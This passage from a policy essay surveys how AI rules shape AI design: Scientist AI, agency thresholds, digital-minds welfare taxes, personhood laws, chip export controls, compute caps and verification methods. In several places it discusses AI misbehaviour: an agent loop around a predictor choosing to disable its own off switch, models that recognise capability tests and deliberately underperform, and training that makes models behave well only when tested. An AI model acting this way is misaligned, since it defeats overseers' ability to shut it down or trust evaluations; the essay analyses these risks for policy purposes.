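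Much of the work was still ahead. LawZero's July announcement of its safety argument, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), described experiments that could test the argument's assumptions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026), an outside researcher, tested whether ordinary models already have the consistency that Scientist AI is meant to learn. Potash asked seven models for probabilities directly, and also for the separate estimates from which the same probabilities can be calculated by averaging, as in the vaccine example. The two answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Several other models were less consistent, and some of their inconsistencies persisted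 when Potash reworded the questions.

In every model, larger contradictions tended to come with less accurate answers. Penalising contradictions during training might therefore make a predictor more accurate. But the results are weak evidence about safety, because a model can give consistent probabilities and still pursue goals, and companies already use the best-performing models as agents.

### Agency thresholds since 2023

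The idea of treating agents differently is older than both proposals. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues suggested that society might set a threshold of agency and keep any system above it out of sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. Under such a rule, developers could still build these systems for other uses.

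They named four characteristics that increase a system's agency: achieving goals without being told how, affecting the world without a person in between, acting as if to maximise some measurable objective, and planning over long periods. They didn't say how to combine these into a single score or where to set the threshold, and they called for research on ways to measure agency.

Agents were crude at the time. Chan and colleagues mention AutoGPT, which called GPT-4 repeatedly to work through a task on someone's computer. Agents now do a substantial share of Anthropic's research. The AI Scientist, an unrelated system with a similar name, takes research from the first idea to a finished paper. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that one of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop. The guidance that several governments issued in 2026 is mostly about how to use agents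 safely. A threshold would now have to remove agents that organisations already rely on, which is harder than keeping them out.

### A loop around a predictor

AutoGPT also shows how people can turn a predictor into an agent. A short program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to pick the one most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out, records the result and starts again. ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) describes a research agent called Albert, built as a simple loop. One part explores, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third chooses what to test next, while a log and a knowledge base record the findings.

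An honest predictor would work just as well in such a loop. Suppose a fraudster asks it how likely each of three emails is to persuade an accountant to send money, and it answers 20%, 35% and 60%. The loop sends the third email. The predictor has no goal of deceiving anyone, but its accuracy makes the fraud more effective.

The loop can also bring back the drive for self-preservation. If the program's goal is to keep a website online for a year, the action most likely to succeed might include disabling the program's off switch. The predictor has no drive to stay on, but the program would choose that action because it helps achieve the goal. Bengio and colleagues themselves regard such subgoals as a nearly universal result of pursuing goals.

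They accept that people could use the Predictor to build agents. They answer that the agent's goal would be in separate code that people can read, and that a guardrail could check each action. This is an advantage over a model with hidden goals. Someone who asks the Predictor whether a plan would kill anyone should get an honest estimate, even if the plan came from an agent. But whoever writes that code can leave the guardrail out, so a company would still have to control access to the Predictor.

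Under Aguirre's definition, a complete Scientist AI might belong in RT-3, because it would be general and highly intelligent, and a short program could make it autonomous. A regulator would have to either treat it like an agent or put it in a lower tier because access to it is limited. The second choice relies on the kind of outside control that safer designs were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Would firms accept tools?

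Chan and colleagues explain that companies prefer more agentic systems because these systems need less human labour and can find solutions that people would miss. For example, AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016 partly with a move that seemed confusing at the time. Armed forces face similar pressure, because a military that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

Aguirre replies that we "may lose surprisingly little" by doing without AGI. Many of the most capable systems are narrow, and tools can help the millions of scientists we already have. He concedes that cures for some diseases would take longer, but argues that people can wait for safe AGI and still receive its benefits, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. This is a good argument for society as a whole, but it's less persuasive to someone who is dying now or to a company whose competitor uses agents.

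Liability is meant to change which kind of AI is most profitable for a company. Suppose an agent would save a bank $10 million a year and a tool would save $6 million. If strict liability added $5 million a year in expected claims against the agent, the bank would do better with the tool. But if a more capable agent saved $20 million, the bank would pay the claims and use it anyway. Aguirre says that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, and relies on licensing and compute caps for those. He also wants an international agreement on the caps, since developers could otherwise move to a country without them.

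Scientist AI depends less on customers giving up agents. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) describes a version that would run alongside an agent and block actions it rated too risky. Companies could adopt it and keep using agents. But the agents would still exist, and the guardrail would have to assess plans from systems that might be more capable than it is.

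### Prohibition or prescription?

Aguirre considers three properties that can each be strong or weak, and severely restricts only one of the eight combinations. Developers could still build expert systems that answer questions, self-driving cars, and general assistants that act by themselves but perform below expert level. Because several different kinds of workable systems remain, the scheme is closer to a prohibition than a prescription below the compute caps.

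However, the restricted combination includes any AI that could live and work independently as a person does. Aguirre accepts this and wants AI to remain a tool instead of becoming a second intelligent species, at least until people decide otherwise after a worldwide discussion. His scheme therefore leaves the engineering of AI largely open but limits, for now, what AI may become.

Bengio and colleagues ask policymakers to favour Scientist AI, which a government could do by funding the research or by accepting the design as one way to earn a licence. Requiring it by law would restrict developers much more, because the design specifies how they must label data and train the system. It would also commit every developer to a method that nobody has fully tested yet.

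## Are there moral reasons to leave the form open or to rule some forms out?

Aguirre, Bengio and their colleagues judge AI designs mostly by the danger they pose to people. But people might also owe something to future AI systems, since some could be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Some writers see this possibility as a reason to welcome many kinds of mind, while others think we shouldn't create certain kinds until we know how to treat them.

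### Two points in a larger space

In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, the biologist Levin argues that humans and today's AI are only two examples from a much larger range of possible minds. Levin studies how groups of cells solve problems. For example, a 24-hour treatment can start a frog's leg regrowing, and the cells then finish regrowing it over a year and a half without further direction. Levin sees simple intelligence in this and expects stranger kinds soon, including robots that contain human cells and people whose implants give them new senses.

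Levin also points out that every adult began as a single cell, and that no clear line separates the stage without a mind from the stage with one. He concludes that a being's origin and material are poor guides to its moral worth. He wants people to prepare for synthbiosis, his term for mutually beneficial relationships between very different beings, though he doesn't claim that current AI has anything like a human mind.

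Levin says that legal systems must begin to adapt, but he doesn't propose any rules. His argument counts against laws that deny a being protection only because it is artificial. It also counts against using similarity to humans as a test, since he thinks similarity predicts neither how dangerous a system is nor what we owe it. His argument still allows limits on what a system does. For example, a pharmacy can demand the same evidence for a prescription whether a doctor, a language model or a half-biological robot wrote it.

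Levin acknowledges that some possible minds "are dangerous", but he doesn't explain how anyone could recognise them before building them, or who should decide. He says the best long-term future he could hope for is one in which intelligent, compassionate beings with meaningful lives supplant humanity. A government can't assume that our successors would be compassionate, and many of its citizens would rather humanity not be supplanted at all.

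The argument is also mainly about how to treat unfamiliar minds once they exist. Parents owe care to the child they have, but that doesn't oblige anyone to have a child. Levin mostly skips whether to create new minds because he considers their arrival inevitable, a view he repeats in a later journal article, *Artificial Intelligences*. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues say people should build diverse intelligences that complement humans, and they call the standard arguments for replicating human intelligence morally unacceptable. So someone can favour variety and still object to one form, the artificial human.

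### A moratorium on artificial suffering

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Metzinger (2021) proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that suffering could increase enormously, because conscious machines could eventually far outnumber people. He argues that nobody should risk such a large and irreversible increase without very good reasons. We can't calculate the risk because we have no good theory of consciousness or suffering, and he considers it unethical to take such a large risk blindly.

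Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone who gave them equal weight would also have to count the happy lives that a ban might prevent.

To make the ban more precise over time, Metzinger lists four conditions that he thinks any system must meet to suffer. The table applies them to a robot whose arm is overheating.

| Condition | What it means for the robot |
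|---|---|
| Consciousness | It has experiences |
| A conscious self-model | It experiences the damage as happening to itself |
| Negative valence | The experience is bad, and the robot wants it to end |
| Transparency | The robot can't recognise the experience as a mere representation, so it can't distance itself from it |

If Metzinger is right, a system that lacks any one of these can't suffer. That would leave room for some kinds of conscious AI, such as one that never has bad experiences. For now, though, he would rule out the self-model, so that nobody deliberately creates even a rudimentary conscious self.

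An inspector would struggle to enforce this ban, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Testing for any kind of self-model would catch ordinary machines, such as a factory arm that tracks its own position. The word "knowingly" also gives companies a reason to avoid studying consciousness, since a company that never studied it could claim it didn't know about the risk. The ban would, however, restrict the scientists who understand the risk best. Metzinger himself warns that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

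*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's proposed moratorium unsound as formulated and says that it rests on a category error. If machines aren't the kind of thing that can suffer, a moratorium would stop useful research without preventing any suffering. But Metzinger's argument works as long as we can't confidently rule out machine suffering.

### Markers, taxes and licences

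Many people who worry about AI welfare have given up on prevention because they think it requires a ban, which they consider politically impossible. The 2026 essay *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* argues that prevention doesn't require a ban. It compares prevention to vaccination, which is worth doing even if some people still fall ill.

Under this approach, officials would look for markers of moral patiency, which are features that make it more likely that a system is a moral patient. Current systems have a few, such as sophisticated cognition. The philosopher lists others that they typically lack:

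- embodiment, meaning that the system has a body;
- continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release;
- certain kinds of recurrent processing, in which later stages of a calculation feed back into earlier ones;
- possibly a global workspace, which makes information available to many parts of the system at once, and representations of the system's own mental states. Some theories of consciousness require one or the other.

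Governments could then discourage designs with more markers by taxing each model according to how likely its markers make it to be a moral patient, and charging more if the developer ran it on a large scale. They could also require an evaluation before release. A model with few markers could go on sale immediately, while one above a set probability of being a moral patient would need further tests. Above a higher threshold, the developer would need a licence, which might require it to let the model leave abusive conversations, promise to preserve the model's weights and interview the model about its welfare.

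The philosopher expects some companies to choose designs with fewer markers to avoid the cost and delay. Companies could also make it a rule to build the design with fewer markers when two seem equally good. Governments could favor tool-like AI over agents in their funding, which tends to suit people who want Tool AI for safety reasons.

These measures name particular features of an AI's form, so their wording isn't neutral. But they restrict form less than Metzinger's ban would, because a developer that needs a design they cover can still build it by paying the tax and meeting the licence conditions.

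### Could developers do without the markers?

The plan works only if developers have a real choice of designs. The essay argues that they do because AI development is path-dependent, meaning early choices can persist even when better options exist. Developers improve their existing systems without searching every alternative, and once an industry has built chips and software around one architecture, replacing them is very expensive. A small incentive now could therefore have a lasting effect.

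This is a fair description of the industry so far, but path dependence can preserve any design. If continual learning becomes standard before governments act, the same costs will make it hard to remove. AI could also weaken path dependence. The philosopher suggests using AI research systems to find designs without markers. Systems that can do this could also search many more designs for profitable ones and rewrite old software cheaply, although new chip factories would still take years to build.

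The plan also assumes that some designs without markers can be just as capable. The philosopher compares this to choosing cement for a skyscraper. One type sets faster, but if the builders are waiting for city inspections anyway, it won't help them finish sooner. A system that stores notes and rereads them might do some of what continual learning does. The essay cites Dario Amodei's view that continual learning may not be crucial to very large gains in capability.

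How plausible this is depends on the marker. Notes may be enough for an office assistant, but a robot that unloads lorries needs a body. The assumption looks weakest for suffering itself. Metzinger expects artificial suffering to become commercially attractive if it helps AI learn faster, because a system that couldn't switch off its pain would be strongly motivated to avoid mistakes in everything it did. He also discusses a proposal by Agarwal and Edelman for a system that would represent bad states without being trapped in them. Such a system might avoid suffering but would need more computation. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) also doubts that anything could do the job of pain without the suffering.

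Many philosophers think that whether a system has a mind depends on what its parts do rather than how engineers built them. If notes did everything that continual learning does, these philosophers would have little reason to treat a system that uses notes differently from one that learns continually. The system with notes might still be a moral patient even though the developer had removed the marker.

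### Paying, switching or hiding

Suppose a company can sell an office assistant that learns continually or one that relies on notes. Evaluators estimate a 3% chance that the learning assistant is a moral patient and a 1% chance that the note-taking one is. The government charges a tax of $2 million a year per percentage point, so the company would pay $6 million a year for the learning assistant or $2 million for the note-taking one.

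The company could also spend $1 million a year disguising the learning assistant as the note-taking one. Inspectors have a 20% chance of catching the company and fining it $10 million, so the disguise costs $3 million on average, plus the lower tax. The table shows the results in millions of dollars a year, compared with selling the note-taking assistant untaxed.

| Choice | If learning earns $10 million more | If learning earns $1 million more |
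|---|---|---|
| Keep learning and pay the tax | 4 | −5 |
| Switch to notes | −2 | −2 |
| Keep learning and hide it | 5 | −4 |

If learning earns only $1 million more, the company switches, as the philosopher hopes, but if it earns $10 million more, the company hides it. A higher tax would make hiding more attractive unless the rate was high enough to make switching the best choice and inspectors were good enough to catch cheats. At the current rate, the company would do better to be honest if its chance of being caught rose above 30%, but it would still keep the learning and pay the tax.

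The essay warns that without measures against gaming, developers could exploit loopholes in the definitions of markers and make the markers harder to detect, and people would then be more likely to mistreat moral patients without realising it. *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, by the same philosopher, adds that developers might move to another country, or remove an indicator but leave the morally important feature in place. For example, a company could train a model never to mention distress. Evaluators would lose some evidence, but the model might be in the same state as before. The philosopher asks researchers to develop measures against such tricks but doesn't yet have a set to offer.

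### Laws on how AI appears

No government has adopted a tax on markers, but several already regulate human-like AI. Their laws deal mostly with how AI appears to users or with its legal status, and much less with what developers may build.

| Law or bill | Status | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Appearance and conduct, with some rules on training |
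| Hawaii's Act 248 | Signed in July 2026 | Appearance and conduct |
| New York's law on companion chatbots | Signed on 28 October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Appearance and conduct towards minors |
| Personhood laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah | Enacted in 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Legal status |
| Tennessee's Senate Bill 837 | Signed in 2026 | Legal status |
| Oklahoma's House Bill 3546 | Passed by the state House in March 2026 | Legal status |
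| Ohio's House Bill 469 | Pending in June 2026 | Legal status, with a statement about what AI is |

China's Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the effect of the December 2025 draft would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text, available in full in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. The same model could therefore be exempt as a tax adviser but covered as a virtual girlfriend. A general assistant that someone confides in every night is harder to classify.

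Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and remind them about the time after two hours of continuous use. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they may not aim to addict users or replace human contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest fine at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Officials can also order a provider to stop the service, which would worry a large company much more.

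A few of the Chinese rules affect development. Providers must make sure their training data fit "socialist core values", and must use methods such as adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to make it misbehave. They also need a new safety assessment if new technology significantly changes the service. But the Measures don't ban any architecture or mention whether an AI has experiences.

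Big Island Video News' *New Artificial Intelligence Laws Enacted in Hawaiʻi* (2026) describes a similar approach in Hawaii. Operators of AI companions must make certain disclosures, plan how to respond to users who mention suicide, and report to the health department every year. The law also targets both addictive features aimed at minors and claims that a chatbot is human.

New York's law is stricter. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes it as forbidding output that could lead a minor to believe a chatbot "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that it also bans flattery and messages that encourage secrecy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the outlet that states are moving from requiring disclosure to regulating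 the underlying design of chatbots, though several of New York's categories are vague. New York's rules mostly concern the design of the conversation, so a company could use the same model for adults and children and change only how it talks.

If a chatbot ever did have something like human emotions, the Chinese rule's disclosure that "you are talking to an AI" would still be true, but the New York ban would prohibit the chatbot from telling a child about those emotions. The ban protects children from a real danger today, since current chatbots can claim feelings they probably don't have. However, if developers trained their models to tell all users that they have no feelings, evaluators would lose a possible, though weak, source of evidence about whether the models are moral patients. Levin also worries about misplaced attachment to objects that only seem to have minds, so his argument is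 compatible with honest labels.

### Laws on what AI is

Laws on personhood concern an AI's legal status, meaning whether it can hold rights and duties as a company does. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have barred government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Tennessee excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed Tennessee's bill, though The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in late June. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee's among four such laws and reports bills in twelve states.

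Ohio's bill goes further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities". Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that under the bill, AI could not own property, run a company or marry, and people would be responsible for any harm it caused. The bill would also rule out the private-law rights that Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI to make humans safer.

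The sponsors have a sensible worry about liability. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Representative Cody Maynard says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that the maker of a self-driving car shouldn't be able to blame the car for a crash. But lawmakers can make companies pay for harm without deciding what AI is, just as they can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without claiming that dogs can't feel pain.

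The same comparison shows that the law can deny personhood without denying protection. Dogs aren't legal persons, yet the law forbids cruelty to them. A declaration that AI is nonsentient is more troubling, because a court could treat it as settling whether cruelty to AI is even possible. The declaration would make builders less likely to be penalized for mistreating an AI that could suffer, without stopping them from building one. A tax on markers would instead make taking that risk more expensive.

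The Regulatory Review objects that every such law permanently closes the question of personhood, but a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. Still, *Digital minds governance*, a summary of discussions with experts, notes that policies passed now could lock in arrangements that are hard to reverse. Companies that had built their business on owning AI would probably resist any change.

The philosopher who proposed taxing markers also opposes permanent rules. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* suggests conditions for ending prevention, such as reliable monitoring of an AI's welfare, enough expert agreement about which systems are moral patients, or institutions able to protect them. Metzinger's moratorium has an end date, which new evidence could bring forward or postpone. Ohio legislators could keep their liability rule, drop the declaration about sentience and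 set a date to review the rest.

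## Do rules with neutral wording stay neutral when enforced?

A rule that names no design can still favour one, and this may become clear only once officials enforce it. Developers may choose whichever design costs least to bring into compliance, or inspectors may be able to approve only what they know how to check. By contrast, a tax on markers of moral patiency names the features it discourages, so anyone can see which designs it favours.

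### Chips with slower links

American limits on chip exports to China are the best-documented case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 define restricted chips by performance thresholds. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded a limit on computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore cut the link speed of its H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its speed on ordinary AI calculations the same, and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 the American government changed the thresholds to cover the H800.

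DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the company's own account of how the hardware affected the model. Because of the chips' slower links, DeepSeek avoided training with tensor parallelism, which splits a single calculation among several chips. It had also designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but connected just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

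V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each piece of text passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. In one typical arrangement, 256 experts are spread across eight servers, and the model picks eight experts for each piece. If those eight were all on different servers, the system would have to send the piece between servers eight times. DeepSeek limited the choice to experts on at most four servers, which halves the maximum number of transfers.

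Zhao and colleagues present this limit as a response to the H800's constraints, but export controls may not explain it. The bottleneck was the network between servers, which was about four times slower than the links inside them. With unrestricted H100s, it would have been about nine times slower than those links, so DeepSeek would have had even more reason to keep each piece of text on a few servers.

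DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that it removed the limit from the next major version. V4 moves data between chips while they are still calculating, so it depends less on fast links. It is still a transformer with a mixture of experts.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits the controls with much more, claiming that hardware constraints "forced" Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods. V3 is efficient. It needs about 250 billion operations to train on each token of text, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that uses all its parameters for every token. But efficiency saves money for any developer. *Pangu Pro MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes mixture-of-experts designs as becoming standard in large language models, so Chinese developers would probably have adopted them without the controls.

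Pangu Pro MoE was itself built to suit particular chips. Huawei's researchers simulated many combinations of width, depth and number of experts on two of the company's Ascend chips and chose the one that ran best. They also divided the 64 experts into eight groups and made the model use one from each, so that every chip does the same amount of work and none has to wait. V3, another version of the same architecture, used a few servers at a time to reduce communication.

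Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a wider effect by counting forks, the copies programmers make of a public software project to change it. Around major American policy announcements, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. That is about one extra fork every seven weeks, compared with one every 83. Chinese research also shifted towards saving compute after 2022. However, the Chinese government was already promoting open-source software before the controls, so the figures show only an association.

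| Change | Evidence that export controls caused it |
|---|---|
| Slower links on the H800 | Strong: Nvidia made the change to comply |
| A smaller cluster for V3 and no tensor parallelism in training | Strong: DeepSeek gives regulation or the slower links as the reason |
| V3's limit of four servers | Mixed: unrestricted chips would have given DeepSeek a similar reason |
| Pangu's equal groups of experts | Indirect: Huawei designed them for its own chips, which it might have done anyway |
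| More use of open models | Association only |
| Mixture-of-experts designs in general | Weak: developers use them elsewhere too |

The controls have therefore clearly changed how one company trained its models, but nobody has shown that they changed what kind of AI it built. That could still happen if Chinese and American chips grow further apart, since each might eventually favour a different family of AI, but so far this is conjecture. Huawei says its chips did some of V4's training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it used, according to The Standard's *China's AI darling DeepSeek previews new model adapted for Huawei chip technology*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report of that plan. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek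 Symbiosis*, the chip analysts Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

Developers can also respond by cheating. The Standard reports that the American government accuses DeepSeek of acquiring banned Nvidia chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that most of the checks it proposes rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the owner, who could falsify documents. A rule that is easy to break has less effect on design, because developers can break it instead of designing around it.

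### Less training, more thinking

A cap on training compute gives developers a reason to get more out of each calculation. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a model with V3's mixture-of-experts design could train on about 4 trillion tokens, while one with Llama's design could train on only 0.4 trillion. The cap doesn't mention either design, but it gives mixture-of-experts models a tenfold advantage in data that has little to do with which design is safer.

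A cap on training compute also favours models that gain more of their ability after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing regimes set thresholds for training compute but impose no duties on inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A developer can let a smaller model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and pick the best answer. The paper suggests that with these methods, an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴. It also lists three other ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model after training it.

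*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) discusses the hypothesis that halving training compute and doubling inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Suppose one model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP to answer a question. If the hypothesis holds, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer to do as well. The lightly trained model uses less compute overall until it has answered 10 billion questions. It would therefore need more compute to serve a chatbot's billion users, but less to answer a few thousand hard questions for a laboratory or a criminal group.

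DeepSeek's two V4 models suggest that more computation at the time of use can replace some, but not all, training computation. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per training token), the small model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the large one about 10²⁵. DeepSeek reports that the small model did about as well as the large one on reasoning tasks when it was allowed to reason for longer. It still did worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the small model falls well below the threshold even though, with longer reasoning, it about matches the reasoning performance of a model that roughly reaches it.

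Better training methods also weaken compute thresholds. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10²⁵ two years later. A developer who also moved work from training to inference at the rate in *Beyond Training* might need only about 10²³ FLOP for training. The two reductions may overlap, so 10²³ is a rough lower limit rather than a forecast.

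None of this proves that thresholds caused the move towards longer reasoning. Customers pay for better answers, so developers had a good reason to make that move anyway. But the tighter a training cap becomes, the more it favours systems that reason at length over systems with more training. Regulators could count inference as well, although a developer can't know before release how much people will use a model. *Beyond Training* notes that even the most detailed defence of the European threshold leaves open how to enforce it on inference.

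### New Zealand's leaking houses

In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code. Walls had to keep out any water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and builders could decide how. Many of them chose the same cheap and fashionable design, a plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame, with no gap for water to drain and often no eaves above. A change in timber standards also let them use untreated pine, which rots quickly when it stays wet.

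Councils and private certifiers approved these houses because the designs looked adequate on paper and leaks took years to appear. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes had failed, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. By then Parliament had passed a law that strengthened inspection and introduced licences for builders.

The building code didn't lead to a healthy variety of walls, even though its wording was neutral. When results are slow to appear, builders compete on what inspectors can see at approval, and a whole industry can adopt the same hidden fault. AI developers could do the same if regulators judged models by a short test before release. They might all adopt whichever training method raised the score most easily, even one that taught models to behave well only when they recognised a test.

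The case doesn't show that performance rules are worse than design rules. A detailed standard allowed the untreated timber, and British Columbia had a similar crisis with leaking apartments under a more prescriptive code. Poor workmanship and weak inspection contributed in both places. New Zealand's inspectors could have cut open a wall and measured the moisture in the frame, but nobody has an equally dependable way to find a hidden fault in an AI model.

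### What inspectors can check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually work by itself and that the six together would compensate for each other's weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but much of the technology for the others doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against someone determined to cheat.

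| What inspectors look at | What they could learn | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many a company has and where they are | Chips that nobody declared |
| Power | Whether a site's activity fits its declared work | What a small workload is for |
| Training runs | Which data and code produced a model | Small experiments beforehand |
| Staff | Whether people know of a secret project | A project with a few loyal members |
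| Finished models | What a model does in tests | The most it could do |

These methods cover only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips running for months, and only rules about measurable properties of models, data and code. A government can confirm that a developer stayed below a compute limit, but it needs a separate argument that the limit makes anyone safer.

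Even large sites are hard to check precisely. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 95% of those hours. The remaining 360,000 chip-hours could supply about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed. That exceeds the draft treaty's upper threshold, so inspectors would have to account for much more than 95% every month.

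Some of these checks would favour particular kinds of AI. Inspectors might confirm a declared training run by repeating part of it and comparing the results, which is easiest when the same calculation always gives exactly the same answer. DeepSeek wrote software to achieve this for V4, mainly to make faults easier to find, and reports little loss of speed. Training would be much harder to repeat for a system that ran on analogue hardware or kept learning from unrecorded events, so such a system would look suspicious even if it were harmless.

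In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider another method that would be fairly simple to install. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. A model running on those chips could still answer questions, because text can pass through a slow connection, but the connection would be too slow for the much larger updates needed to train one model across many groups. The limit isn't written for any particular architecture, yet it suits a finished language model that fits on 128 chips. A system that needed thousands of chips working closely together, or that learned continually by sharing updates with its other copies, might not run at all.

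### Checking research

Compute limits don't stop people from discovering better methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying a ban on such research, but does not decide which research to ban. These checks range from sting operations and lie detectors to AI systems that read a company's code and flag anything suspicious.

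Small experiments are almost impossible to detect. Scher cites an analysis which concluded that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind V3 and another leading model with less computing power than eight H100s. Large experiments are easier to detect, and many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a larger one. But once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will still need chips but won't need human experts, who might reveal it.

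Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at detecting secret projects, and automated checks on code and on how people use models to work best at declared organisations. Scher also considers reviews of training runs especially valuable, because a secret discovery is most useful there. Someone who finds a better method on a hidden cluster will probably want to use it in a big data centre, where inspectors can review the training code. The inspectors would check that every method was "either previously known or irrelevant to frontier AI."

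This review would affect the form AI takes more than any other measure in Scher's catalogue. Like the draft treaty's list of approved techniques, it would favour familiar designs, because any new design that mattered to frontier AI would fail the review. Even Scientist AI would need an exception, because its training method is new. Scher also suggests that chips might be restricted to running models on an approved list, because it is hard to rule out that an unknown model could do forbidden research. Developers of approved models would then have a lasting advantage over anyone with a different idea.

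### A cap on code

Scher suggests, as an example, limiting code to 5% of a model's training data to stop developers from building AI that could automate forbidden research. The finished model would also have to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. The proposal doesn't specify an architecture, and software could separate much of the code from the rest of the data.

The cap limits code's share of the training data rather than its amount. It would allow a developer with Pangu's 13 trillion pieces of training text to include 0.65 trillion pieces of code, and one with the 33 trillion used for the larger V4 model to include 1.65 trillion. Verification methods are also too imprecise for this rule. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could check a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it. If the unchecked tenth were all code, that would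 be twice what the cap allows.

The test score is meant to catch models that become good at research anyway. But testers can't currently measure the upper limit of a model's abilities, as Scher acknowledges, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. Developers would have an incentive to train their models to do this. The ceiling would then favour models that hide their abilities, which is worse than having no ceiling, because officials would trust the result.

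Even so, the rule leaves much of AI's form open. Developers could use any architecture, and the cap would hardly affect a protein predictor or a translation system. It mainly restricts what a system can do, and an assistant that programs as well as today's agents would probably be illegal. The cap would also burden some designs for reasons unrelated to danger. A mathematical system that learns from computer-checked proofs trains almost entirely on something that looks like code, and so does a system that solves ordinary problems by writing small programs that people can inspect. The second might be easier to oversee than a language model. Lawmakers could exempt such systems, but inspectors would then have to decide which code teaches AI research, and they couldn't do that with a simple count.

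### Reactors without water

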